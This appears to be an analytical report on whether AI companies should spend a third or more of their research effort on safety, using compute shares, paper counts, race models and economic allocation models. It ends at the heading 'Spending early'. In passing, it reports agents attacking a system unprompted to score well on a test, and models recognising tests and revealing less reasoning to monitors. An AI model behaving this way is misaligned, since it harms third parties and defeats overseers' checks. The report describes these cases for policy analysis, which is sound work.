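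According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, Anthropic says that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the compute share does not directly represent its overall effort on safety. This is a fair point. For example, Anthropic's experiment on weak models supervising stronger ones used little compute, though finding out why its result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models is likely to take much more. If safety teams choose small experiments because they expect small allocations, their low compute use does not show how much they need.

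Compute is easier to verify than the other measures. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). An auditor can compare a company's records of chip use with the number of chips it has, but there is no similar check on how much attention its chief executive gives to safety.

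OpenAI says its new monitoring system adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, which Constantin describes as the company's riskiest. This figure isn't safety's share of compute, and it is unrelated to OpenAI's older pledge to give 20% of its compute to alignment research. If the system covered all research, monitoring would take one-sixth of the combined compute for research and monitoring. If it covered a tenth of the research, monitoring would take about 2%. In both cases, most of the monitoring compute would go to watching agents at work, which protects people but isn't research. A company that counted it as safety work could report a much higher safety share without starting any new projects.

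An industry-wide estimate would require figures comparable to Anthropic's 6% from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and others. Wheatley reports that Anthropic described its methods in detail so that other developers could take the same measurements. Finke describes a common belief that Anthropic devotes more to making AI go well than any other company. If so, 6% may be towards the top of the range, but the belief rests on reputation, and one company's figure can't confirm it.

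### Money and staff

The one-third target is defined in terms of money, the measure for which public evidence is weakest. Anthropic chose to measure how much of its research AI does, how well it oversees its agents, and how it divides its compute, but not headcount or pay.

The compute figure still limits what the money share can be. Let *c* be the fraction of a company's research budget that goes to compute, and *p* be safety's share of the rest, which is mostly pay. If every team pays the same price for a chip-hour and safety uses 6% of the compute, then:

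safety's share of the budget = 0.06*c* + *p*(1 − *c*)

If half the budget goes to compute, safety would need 61% of the remaining money to reach one-third of the total. If compute takes 70%, safety would need 97% of the rest. If compute takes more than 71%, safety can't reach one-third even if every researcher works on it. For safety to match capabilities one to one, the limit on compute is 53%.

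Frontier developers probably spend more of their research money on compute than on people. If so, a company that divided its compute as Anthropic does would spend less than a third of its research money on safety unless well over half of its research payroll went to safety. With a quarter of the payroll in safety, safety's share of the money would be about 16% if compute took half the budget and about 10% if compute took four-fifths. These figures are illustrations, not estimates of Anthropic's accounts, but they show the limit of the caveat about cheap safety research, which can be good without taking up a third of a budget.

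Acknowledgments in papers give a rough idea of who funds safety research outside the companies. Among the safety papers in the conference count, 120 credit Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker. The next two philanthropic funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute, have 10 and 8. A paper may credit a grant of any size, so these counts don't measure dollars, but they suggest that philanthropic support for this work depends heavily on one donor.

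Adding up grants from dedicated safety funders would also miss most of the work. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, the count linked only 150 to a known safety organisation or funder. It missed some links, but probably too few to change this conclusion. Universities, general science agencies and companies presumably support most of the other authors. A world total would have to include the part of their ordinary budgets spent on safety research, and count a project only once when a company and a charity share its costs. Without those figures, any total for philanthropic, government and company spending would be mostly guesswork.

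A foundation can pay for salaries and experiments on smaller models with far less than a leading system costs, but it would need an enormous programme to repeat even one frontier training run for safety research. More charitable or public money could therefore raise safety's share of researchers and papers quite quickly while hardly changing its share of compute.

Headcount would be simpler to report than money, but it is becoming less informative as AI does more of the research. IT之家 reports that Claude was leading about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. A separate Claude model judged the level of automation, so the exact figure needs some caution. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports that the company's systems can now carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.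 The company expects an automated AI researcher to be able to work on safety as well. If agents do much of the work, ten safety researchers with plenty of compute may get more done than fifty with very little.

### How far each measure is from the targets

The table shows how many times larger each measured share would have to be to reach one-third or one-half. If all research is one or the other, a share of one-half means a one-to-one ratio of safety to capabilities research.

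| Measure | Safety share | To reach one-third | To reach one-half |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI articles, 2017–2022 (ETO) | 2% | 17 times | 25 times |
| Papers at leading conferences, 2026 | 8.3% | 4 times | 6 times |
| Universities' generative AI papers, 2020–2025 (Strauss and colleagues) | 13% | 2.6 times | 3.8 times |
| Companies' generative AI papers, 2020–2025 (Strauss and colleagues) | 18% | 1.9 times | 2.8 times |
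| Anthropic's research compute, one week in July 2026 (EconoTimes) | 6% | 5.6 times | 8.3 times |

Every measured share is below both targets, and differences in definition are unlikely to close the gaps in the first two rows or the last. Safety's share of the companies' papers comes closest, but secrecy probably inflates it. The conference share is growing fastest. At its average growth rate since 2019, it would pass one-third in about three years, though that rate is high largely because the count started at nine papers. Safety's share of papers could then reach the target while its share of compute stayed the same.

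If Anthropic's July split was typical, giving safety one-third of the same research compute would cut other research's compute by 29%, and giving it half would cut it by 47%. To reach those shares without cutting other research, the company would need 41% more research compute for one-third and 88% more for half.

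## The argument for comparable investment, premise by premise

Supporters of comparable investment seldom write out their whole argument. It runs roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI carries serious risks.
2. Research can reduce those risks.
3. Companies left alone do too little of this research.
4. The next unit of effort, whether money, staff or compute, now does more good in safety research than in capabilities research.
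5. So safety's share should rise to a level comparable with that of capabilities research.

The 2024 *Science* paper by Bengio and colleagues comes closest to stating the full argument. It argues at some length that the risks are serious, that research can help, and that competition leads companies to cut corners. It says much less about where the next dollar would do the most good before giving its figure of one-third.

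### How serious the risks are

Bengio and colleagues start from companies' goal of building a general system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. They see no fundamental reason for progress to stop at the human level. A system that reached that level could also work faster than any person and run in millions of copies.

Such a system might pursue undesirable goals, which someone could give it deliberately or ordinary training could produce by accident. The reward signal usually captures only part of what the developer meant, and no training data covers every situation the system will meet later. People might then be unable to stop it, since AI is already improving at hacking, persuasion and planning. The paper also describes a less dramatic way to lose control, in which companies and armies hand decisions to AI because those that keep paying people to check its work fall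 behind.

The paper puts no probability on any of this. It relies instead on the claim that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. That is a good reason to spend something on safety, but it would also justify some preparation against almost any disaster, however unlikely, so it is little help in deciding how much to spend.

Researchers who do give probabilities disagree widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a late-2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI venues. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. These are opinions about something that has never happened, and expertise in building AI may not help much in forecasting its effects.

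The best-developed sceptical view is "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI's effects to take decades to spread, as those of electricity and the internet did, because organisations change slowly. That would leave time to fix problems as they appear, and they think familiar controls such as audits, limited access and monitoring can keep people in charge. They accept that AI will cause accidents and that people will misuse it, but they reject planning policy around a superintelligence that escapes control.

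Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more dismissive. In May 2024 he wrote that nobody yet had even a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat, and compared worrying about control to worrying in 1925 about the safety of jet airliners. The remark about cats now looks wrong, since agents carry out research tasks that take skilled people days. The comparison with aircraft is a better argument, because engineers made jets safe by working on actual jets, and the same may prove true of AI. But it was an argument for waiting until there were powerful systems to work on, and those systems now exist.

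In the Hugging Face break-in, agents that nobody had told to attack anyone did so because of how they predicted a test would score them, which is close to the failure that Bengio and colleagues describe. But the damage was small and ordinary security monitoring detected the attack, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The incident makes it hard to deny that the risks are serious enough to deserve research. It doesn't settle whether they include extinction, which matters much more to the case for giving safety a very large share of research investment than to the case for a moderate share.

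### Whether research can reduce them

A company can often make a model more capable by training a bigger one on more compute. Bengio and colleagues argue that most safety problems aren't solved this way and need research of their own. They admit that they "do not know if technical work can fundamentally solve these challenges in time", but they are hopeful because few people have tried. That is a fair reason for hope, though people may also neglect a field because it is hard.

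By 2026 there was some evidence that safety methods work, such as OpenAI's calculation that its monitor would have caught the Hugging Face agents in time and Anthropic's small experiment on weak models supervising strong ones. But safety methods are not keeping up well with the models. OpenAI's monitor depends on reading a model's reasoning, and *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that the newest models' outputs show less about how they reach their answers. Tests have also become less reliable because models more often recognise them. So some safety research goes into replacing methods that used to work. This makes a steady budget more important, although the protection bought today may last only a year or two.

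Narayanan and Kapoor object instead that developers often can't make a model safe by working on the model. A marketing department and a fraudster might ask for the same persuasive email. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen defences elsewhere, such as spam filters and software security. This is partly a dispute over which research to fund. Bengio and colleagues want a third of budgets to go to research that includes tools for detecting and resisting AI-enabled attacks, so a sceptic about alignment could still support part of their proposal. The two camps disagree more about the long run, because Bengio and colleagues expect future AI to get around defences built by people. They think stronger defences would have to use AI, which somebody must first make safe.

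### Why companies might do too little

The simplest reason is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide. Suppose a safety project costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one in a thousand. On average it saves $100 million, ten times its cost. But if the company is worth only $2 billion, that is the most it can lose, so the project saves it only $2 million on average and it has no financial reason to pay for it. Optimists quoted by Mills point to legal liability as a remedy. Liability does help, but a company can't pay out more than it owns or is insured for.

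Shared knowledge gives companies another reason to underspend on safety research. A company that discovers a better way to detect deception in models bears the whole cost, and once it publishes, its competitors get the method free. But this applies to capabilities research too, since methods leak and staff change jobs. AI companies also aren't fully paid for the benefits society gets from new medicines and cheaper services. So companies may do too little of both kinds of research, which doesn't by itself justify shifting effort from one to the other. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly argues that racing can produce too much or too little safety research, depending on how the returns to safety research compare with those to other research.

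The third reason is the race between AI companies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls it a collective action problem, in which every company invests less in safety than it would like but gains little on its competitors.

### A race worked through in small numbers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small model of this idea. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

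Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to every team. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards rivals. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, explain that an enmity of 0.4 means a team considers a rival's victory 40% as bad as disaster.

In a race between two teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, losing is as bad as disaster. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, and both take complete precautions, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its precautions to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team has the same reason to cut its precautions.

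The teams stop cutting when both reach 0.5. A team that cut to 0.4 would again win 59.5% of the time, but its expected payoff would be about 0.24, less than the 0.25 it gets by staying at 0.5. At 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50%, so each team can expect half of what it would have had if both had remained careful, and neither is more likely to win.

The general formula comes from balancing the gain from a small cut against its cost. Cutting precautions by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway, where *n* is the number of teams. The two balance when

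*s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster = 1 − *μ*/(*en*)

as long as *μ* is less than *en*. Otherwise the teams take complete precautions. With *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster is:

| Number of teams | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

The race gets more dangerous with more teams and with more enmity. Bova and colleagues use this to study a pledge that the winner will give away part of its profits. Suppose the two teams pledge half of the prize to causes that they value at 60% of their own victory. By Bova and colleagues' formula, this reduces the effective enmity from 1 to 0.625, and the chance of disaster then falls from 50% to 20%. It falls because losing is less bad for each team, not because the teams have become more cautious by nature.

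Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, use a richer model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts the balance towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of the AI to them is negative. In an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a firm that stays out would suffer from a disaster anyway, so it may as well try to win. This could be why some company leaders warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while investing billions in the same technology.

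Not every model predicts a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability passes a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research and institutions improve. When the danger beyond the threshold is low, the firms race. When it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can restrain each other without government intervention because each expects to lose its future profits otherwise. At intermediate levels of danger, both outcomes are possible. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, but even very fast progress doesn't rule out a race.

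The models also give different results on openness. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's two-team example, disaster becomes more likely if the teams learn each other's capabilities (67% instead of 50%), because a leader with a close rival cuts more precautions. Fudenberg and Koh find that hiding capabilities makes restraint harder, since a firm can build up a lead before its rival responds. The results differ because the firms in the second model can react to each other, while the teams in the first choose only once. Real companies do react, so the second model is probably the better guide here.

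Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of companies ignoring the danger they impose on others from the effect of racing for a prize. In an illustrative scenario with three racing companies, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. It falls to 12% if speed no longer helps a company win the prize, and to 33% if speed still helps but each company counts all the danger its own research adds. A shared rule that removes both problems brings it to 6%. The inputs are assumptions, so the percentages aren't forecasts, but they suggest that making companies pay for harm would leave much of the risk in place while they still compete to be first.

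These models explain most convincingly why a company would rush a test or release an AI system early, but they apply less well to safety research. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the losing team's precautions protect nobody, whereas a published safety method protects people whichever team wins. A company with spare staff and chips can also fund such research without delaying its next AI system. If it lacks either, as seems common with compute, safety research slows it down just as precautions do in the model.

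### Whether customers and recruits reward safety

Amodei accepts that commercial competition pushes companies towards lower standards, but argues that a "Race to the Top" counteracts this. Many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar influence.

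Narayanan and Kapoor make a related argument about self-driving cars, where companies with poor safety records fell behind those with good ones, though they attribute this partly to regulation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also predicts that fierce competition will lead to a lot of safety investment for many kinds of accident. Customers notice when an AI assistant deletes their files, and they can switch to a competitor.

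These incentives work best for failures that buyers can see and that happen often enough to affect a reputation. A model that would help make a biological weapon, or that behaves well only while someone is watching, may look the same to a customer as a safe one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds signs that such risks are neglected, such as leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Recruits are better informed than customers, but they too can reward only what they know about. Until Anthropic published its compute figure in September 2026, an applicant who wanted to join the company with the highest safety share had little evidence of which company that was. Amodei's account is also one executive's recollection, and it is favorable to the company.

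In video testimonials covered by The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said their companies celebrated those who build new models more than those who urge caution. The safety nonprofit Palisade Research collected the videos, so the speakers aren't a fair sample of staff. One speaker, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both companies, thinks the companies exaggerate how much competition constrains them. If he is right, companies underspend on safety partly by choice and could do more without waiting for an agreement.

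So companies probably do too little research on rare and severe harms. The case that they also do too little on everyday failures is weak, and competition may already lead them to do about enough.

### Where the next unit does more good

Even if companies neglect safety research, the next dollar might still do more good in capabilities research, which could lead to new medicines or cheaper energy. The usual argument for spending it on safety is that safety research gets so few resources. If a company puts 6% of its research compute into safety, it has probably already run its best capabilities experiments, while good safety experiments may still need compute.

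Gan models this in an 18-month scenario that runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field. At full speed, half of all compute goes to capabilities research and 5% to safety. Moving one percentage point of compute from capabilities to safety would delay the end of the period by about three days and speed up safety learning by about 5%. Anyone who accepts those figures would probably make the trade. But both estimates follow from curves that Gan assumed, and nobody has measured the real ones.

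#### Too few people and too few good projects

*Expert Survey* (2025) lists a shortage of researchers with the necessary technical skills as one of the field's bottlenecks. If a funder suddenly doubled safety budgets, some of the money would go into higher pay for the same people. The shortage is a good argument against growing very fast. It applies less to a frontier developer, which could ask some of its many capabilities researchers to change teams. They already know the models and use many of the same techniques. The argument also doesn't apply to compute that existing safety teams could use now.

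Researchers have proposed many directions for safety research. *Expert Survey* asked researchers to rate 105 areas of work on AI reliability and security by importance and tractability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* sets out an agenda on which dozens of researchers from universities and AI developers broadly agree. Its steering committee included scientists from China, Singapore and the West. But agreement on an agenda doesn't show that the work will succeed, and *Expert Survey* reports considerable uncertainty about which directions reduce risk most for the effort.

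*AI Security Priorities* (2026) addresses the question more directly. With more than 20 experts taking part, it scores areas of security work for cost-effectiveness, weighing each area's importance against the effort it needs and how much others are already doing. The ranking helps a funder choose among security projects, but it can't show that the best of them is more cost-effective than a capabilities project, because the experts compared security projects only with each other.

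#### Diminishing returns

Each further unit of safety research probably achieves less than the one before. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes this in an extension of its race model, and Gan assumes it too. In Gan's model, half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share, so five times the compute produces only about 1.6 times the learning.

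That can still help a lot. In Gan's model, raising every company's safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. The chance would fall further if the companies didn't respond by raising capabilities research from 50% of compute to 75%. They can do both by taking all the remaining compute away from customers, who bring in no income in the model. Real companies need that income, so they would probably respond less. But a larger safety share could still make them feel safe enough to speed up, and a demand that covers only safety's share wouldn't prevent that.

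#### Waiting for better models, or for AI to do the work

Much safety research needs frontier models, but this is a better argument for giving safety researchers access to existing models than for building better models first and studying them afterwards. In Gan's scenario, capability reaches its halfway point only after about 15 of the 18 months, and three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. Researchers who waited for the most informative models would have very little time to use what they learned.

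The hardest objection to answer is that AI may soon do safety research itself, which would make paying for a year of a researcher's work today look expensive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collects evidence that AI already contributes meaningfully to AI research. For example, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The paper also quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's forecast of a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system could build its own successor without help.

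If that happens, routine safety experiments will get much cheaper, and it may be sensible to postpone some of them. But capabilities experiments will get cheaper too, so safety won't catch up automatically. People will also need a way to tell whether an AI's safety findings are right. That is a research problem they should solve before relying on the findings, so the objection changes which work should come first.

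At current levels, the next unit of investment probably does more good in safety than in capabilities, at least in work on severe risks that uses compute or people a company already has. The evidence is mostly indirect, consisting of safety's small current share, a long list of proposals, and plausible assumptions about diminishing returns.

### From "more" to "a third"

If all of this is right, it shows that safety research should get more than it does now, but not how much more. Suppose a company has 100 units of research effort and gives 6 to safety. The next unit would do 30 points of good in safety and 10 in capabilities. Assuming for simplicity that capabilities research stays at 10 points per unit, the company should move effort to safety until the next unit there is also worth 10.

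How much the company should spend on safety depends on how quickly the returns diminish. If the value of the next unit is inversely proportional to the amount already spent, the company should stop at 18 units. If it is inversely proportional to the square of that amount, the company should stop at about 10, and if to the square root, at 54. All three calculations start from the same facts, and 6 units is too little in each. The range includes one-third, but it also includes 10% and one-half.

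Bengio and colleagues give no calculation for their figure of at least one-third of budgets, which they introduce with the words "Given the stakes." Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of the paper, called one-third the minimum in the University of Oxford press release, also without deriving it. According to the release, the US AI Safety Institute had an annual budget of $10 million, while the Food and Drug Administration had $6.7 billion. Both are government agencies, so their budgets don't show how a company should divide its research.

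Surveys of AI researchers leave the same gap. *Thousands of AI Authors* asked "How much should society prioritize AI safety research", compared with how much it does now. Of the 1,329 people who answered, 70% said more or much more, about the same proportion as in 2022. 55% of respondents to another question thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research, so researchers weren't simply echoing public alarm. But the question about priority didn't offer percentages, so the 70% would include both someone who wanted safety's share to go from 2% to 3% and someone who wanted 50%.

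Support for slowing down is a separate matter. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. They aren't necessarily worried about extinction. When another survey asked AI researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI, only 3% prioritised existential risks.

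### Whether a simple ratio works as a rule of thumb

A ratio could be useful even if nobody can derive it. Companies and governments often set round targets for things they can't calculate, and the exact figure hardly matters while a company is far below it. A company that spends 6% on safety should start by raising that share, whether its target is 20% or 33%.

The race models add a better argument. In the two-team example, both teams do twice as well if both take full precautions, and neither gives up its chance of winning, but each needs to know that the other will do the same. Rivals can agree on and check a simple public number more easily than a judgement about marginal returns. For that purpose, it matters more that everyone accepts the number than that it is exactly right. If companies reacted as they do in Gan's model, the number would also need to come with a limit on speed.

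One-third has more serious faults as a permanent rule. Bengio and colleagues ask both large technology companies and public funders to meet it. But a science agency that funds little frontier capabilities research might sensibly put well over a third of its AI money into safety, while a company that only adapts other people's models may have few safety experiments worth running. A fixed share also stays the same even if the danger grows or shrinks. In the same paper, Bengio and colleagues call for rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows, but their proposed budget share doesn't adjust in this way.

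Moving toward the ratio in stages is easier to defend than adopting it outright. A company with a 6% safety share could double it by cutting its other research by about 6%, then check whether its safety teams still had good experiments waiting for chips. If they did, it could double the share again. By then it would have some evidence of how quickly the returns diminish, which the argument for any particular ratio currently lacks.

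## What economic models say about the right share

Economists who model safety spending all start from the rule that resources should be moved between uses until the last unit does equal good in each. This rule gives no reason to prefer equal shares.

### Why equal value rarely means equal shares

Suppose both kinds of research have square-root returns. A share *s* of compute then produces value *b*√*s*, where *b* measures how much that kind of research matters. The last unit is worth *b*/(2√*s*), and making this equal for the two kinds gives

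safety share ÷ capabilities share = (*b* for safety ÷ *b* for capabilities)²

The shares are equal only if the two kinds of research matter exactly equally. Squaring also magnifies small differences, so if safety research matters one and a half times as much as capabilities research, it should get 69% of the compute. Gan derives the same rule for three uses. In one example, capabilities research matters twice as much as either safety research or serving customers, so it gets two-thirds of the compute and the other two get a sixth each.

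The right share also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If value rises with the share to the power *α*, the exponent in the formula is 1/(1 − *α*) instead of 2. When safety research matters twice as much as capabilities research, it should get 70% if *α* is 0.2 and 97% if *α* is 0.8. If more capability would do net harm, capabilities research should get nothing under this rule, unless a deadline forces the company to make some progress.

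An economic model can be used to calculate the right share for safety research only after someone has supplied the returns to safety and capabilities research. The models below differ mostly in where those figures come from.

### A whole country's spending

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the rule to a country. In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk that AI wipes out humanity. The danger comes once, after about ten years. Jones assumes that companies will develop AI anyway, and in the main case counts only the lives of people already alive.

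The person should keep spending until the last dollar of lost consumption is worth as much as the extra chance of survival it buys. That gives

*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

Here *s* is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, *δ* is the risk, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, in years of consumption. *η* is the effectiveness of spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or around 180 years of average consumption. With a risk of 1% and an *η* of just 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8%.

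Jones then calibrates a fuller version of the model, in which the risk is 1% without any spending. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The table shows how this result changes when one input changes at a time.

| Input (baseline) | Lower value | Spending, % of GDP | Higher value | Spending, % of GDP |
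|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending (1%) | 0.5% | 8.3 | 2% | 23.2 |
| Part of the risk that money can remove (50%) | 20% | 5.9 | 80% | 20.8 |
| Part of that removed by one year's GDP (50%) | 20% | 7.2 | 80% | 12.5 |
| Value of a life ($10 million) | $5 million | 8.3 | $15 million | 20.2 |
| Years until the danger (10) | 5 | 16.9 | 20 | 10.2 |

Optimal spending depends most on the size of the risk and how much of it money can remove. It falls if money hardly works, and also if money works so well that less is needed. Counting one future generation, as large as today's population, nearly doubles optimal spending to 29.5% of GDP. An initial risk of 0.1% reduces it to zero. In ten million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in about a third of the runs.

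Jones cites Covid to make such numbers seem less outlandish. Faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity. As Jones admits, there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount, and the pandemic was short. Still, the comparison shows that people will accept large losses to avoid a small risk of death, at least for a year or two.

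The percentages look too high even on Jones's own inputs, though. In the baseline, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 a person, but the spending costs about $134,000 a person. The model seems to mix units, because it measures spending against ten years' income but the value of life in single years of consumption. With matching units, the best level of spending in the baseline is zero, by this reference's calculation.

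Safety spending can still be worthwhile. Spending 1% of GDP a year for a decade costs about $8,500 a person, which is justified if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points. Jones's baseline curve gives a reduction of only about 0.03 points. With an initial risk of 5%, which is one of the median estimates in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the same curve gives 0.17 points, and the spending is worthwhile. Whether to spend 1% of GDP therefore depends on how large the risk is and how much the first dollars reduce it, and researchers have better-informed opinions about the size of the risk than about the effect of those dollars.

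Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that even if the risk of doom is about 1%, a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it. They call the present underinvestment in safety "colossal". But the 10% is what it would be worth to remove the risk completely, which no research programme can guarantee, so it can't serve as a budget for safety research.

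Neither model divides a research budget between safety and capabilities. One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, roughly 13 times Anthropic's annualised spending on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, based on a figure Gan takes from the company's registration statement. A programme of that size would have to fund much more than safety research and would be compatible with almost any ratio of safety to capabilities research.

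### One company's compute

Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* addresses the question more directly. It models a single company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and serving customers. The company can run more safety experiments without slowing capabilities research by selling less to customers and using the compute this frees. At "full speed", capabilities research gets 50% of compute, safety research 5% and customers 45%. The company's compute doubles every six months throughout the 18-month scenario.

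Three equations do most of the work:

- gain in capability per month = *φ*(*F*) × √(*xK*)
- gain in safety knowledge per month = *σ* × [½ + ½√(*s*/5%)]
- danger per month = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × gain in capability per month] × e^(−*S*)

In the first equation, *F* is capability, *x* is the capabilities share and *K* is the company's total compute. The factor *φ* rises tenfold over the scenario because better models do research faster. Because of the square root, half the compute gives about 71% of the speed.

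In the second, *s* is the safety share. The fixed ½ stands for learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what the company learns by studying models already in use.

The third is the hazard equation, which includes two kinds of risk. State risk, *h*, is the danger of running models of a given capability for another month. Step risk, *k*, is the danger of each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Each 0.69 added to safety knowledge, *S*, halves both risks from then on. The monthly danger adds up to a total, *H*, and the chance of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, is 1 − e^(−*H*). At full speed *H* is 1.39, so the chance is 75%.

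### An equal split, worked through

We calculated the figures under this heading using Gan's formulas. Suppose customers keep their 45% and the company splits the rest equally between capabilities and safety research, giving each 27.5%.

Safety research then has 5.5 times its usual share. The square root of 5.5 is 2.35, so learning runs at ½ + ½ × 2.35, or about 1.67 times its usual speed.

Capabilities research runs at √(27.5/50), or 0.74 of its usual speed for a given model and stock of chips. The new end date is when the company has done as much research as it would have done by the original one. Compute doubles every six months and research speed rises with its square root, so research speed doubles every twelve months. At full speed, the company reaches the endpoint in 18 months, after 2^(18/12) − 1 = 1.83 units of research. At 0.74 of that speed, it reaches the endpoint when 2^(*t*/12)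 − 1 = 1.83/0.74 = 2.47, which is at month *t* = 21.5.

A 45% cut in capabilities research therefore delays the endpoint by only three and a half months, partly because the slower company has more chips for its later research. If compute didn't grow, the endpoint would come at about month 24. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper, gives the same delay formula and proves that it holds regardless of how much model improvements speed up research.

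The equal split changes two things at once, so it is worth separating them.

| Capabilities | Safety | Customers | Endpoint (month) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 45% | 18 | 75% |
| 27.5% | 5% | 67.5% | 21.5 | 67% |
| 50% | 27.5% | 22.5% | 18 | 44% |
| 27.5% | 27.5% | 45% | 21.5 | 33% |

The risk falls by eight points if the company slows down and gives the chips to customers, but by 31 points, with no delay, if it takes the chips from customers and gives them to safety research. Delay is also more useful when safety has a larger share of compute, since each extra month brings more learning. Delay reduces *H* by 19% when safety has 5% of compute and by 31% when it has 27.5%. At least in this model, spending more on safety and slowing down help each other, but the extra spending accounts for most of the reduction in risk.

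An equal split isn't special here either. With 10% for capabilities research and 45% for safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls further, to about 10%, and the endpoint comes at month 28. A company that cared only about reducing the risk would give safety research a far larger share than capabilities research. The drawbacks of delay and lost service limit how far it goes.

### How much customers are willing to lose

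In Gan's model, a regulator chooses the shares that minimise risk, subject to two limits. Customers can't lose more than a stated fraction of the service they would have had over the 18 months. No stage of capability can come more than 12 months late, because a rival might overtake the company.

The next table gives the fixed shares that the regulator would choose before knowing how productive safety research is. The shares depend on whether customers can use all the chips freed at the endpoint, when capabilities research ends, or have no use for more than 45% of the company's compute.

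| Service customers may lose | Capabilities / safety, if customers can use the freed chips | Capabilities / safety, if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 50% / 14.5% | 41% / 14% |
| 34.5% | 49.5% / 30.5% | 29.5% / 27% |
| 69.1% | 36.5% / 41.5% | 21.5% / 41% |

The split is nearly equal in only one case, at 29.5% and 27%. In the others, the ratio ranges from more than three to one in favour of capabilities research to almost two to one in favour of safety. Much of that range comes from how much service customers are allowed to lose, which is a political judgement. Anyone who defends an equal split on economic grounds therefore also has to defend a particular loss of service.

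### Spending early

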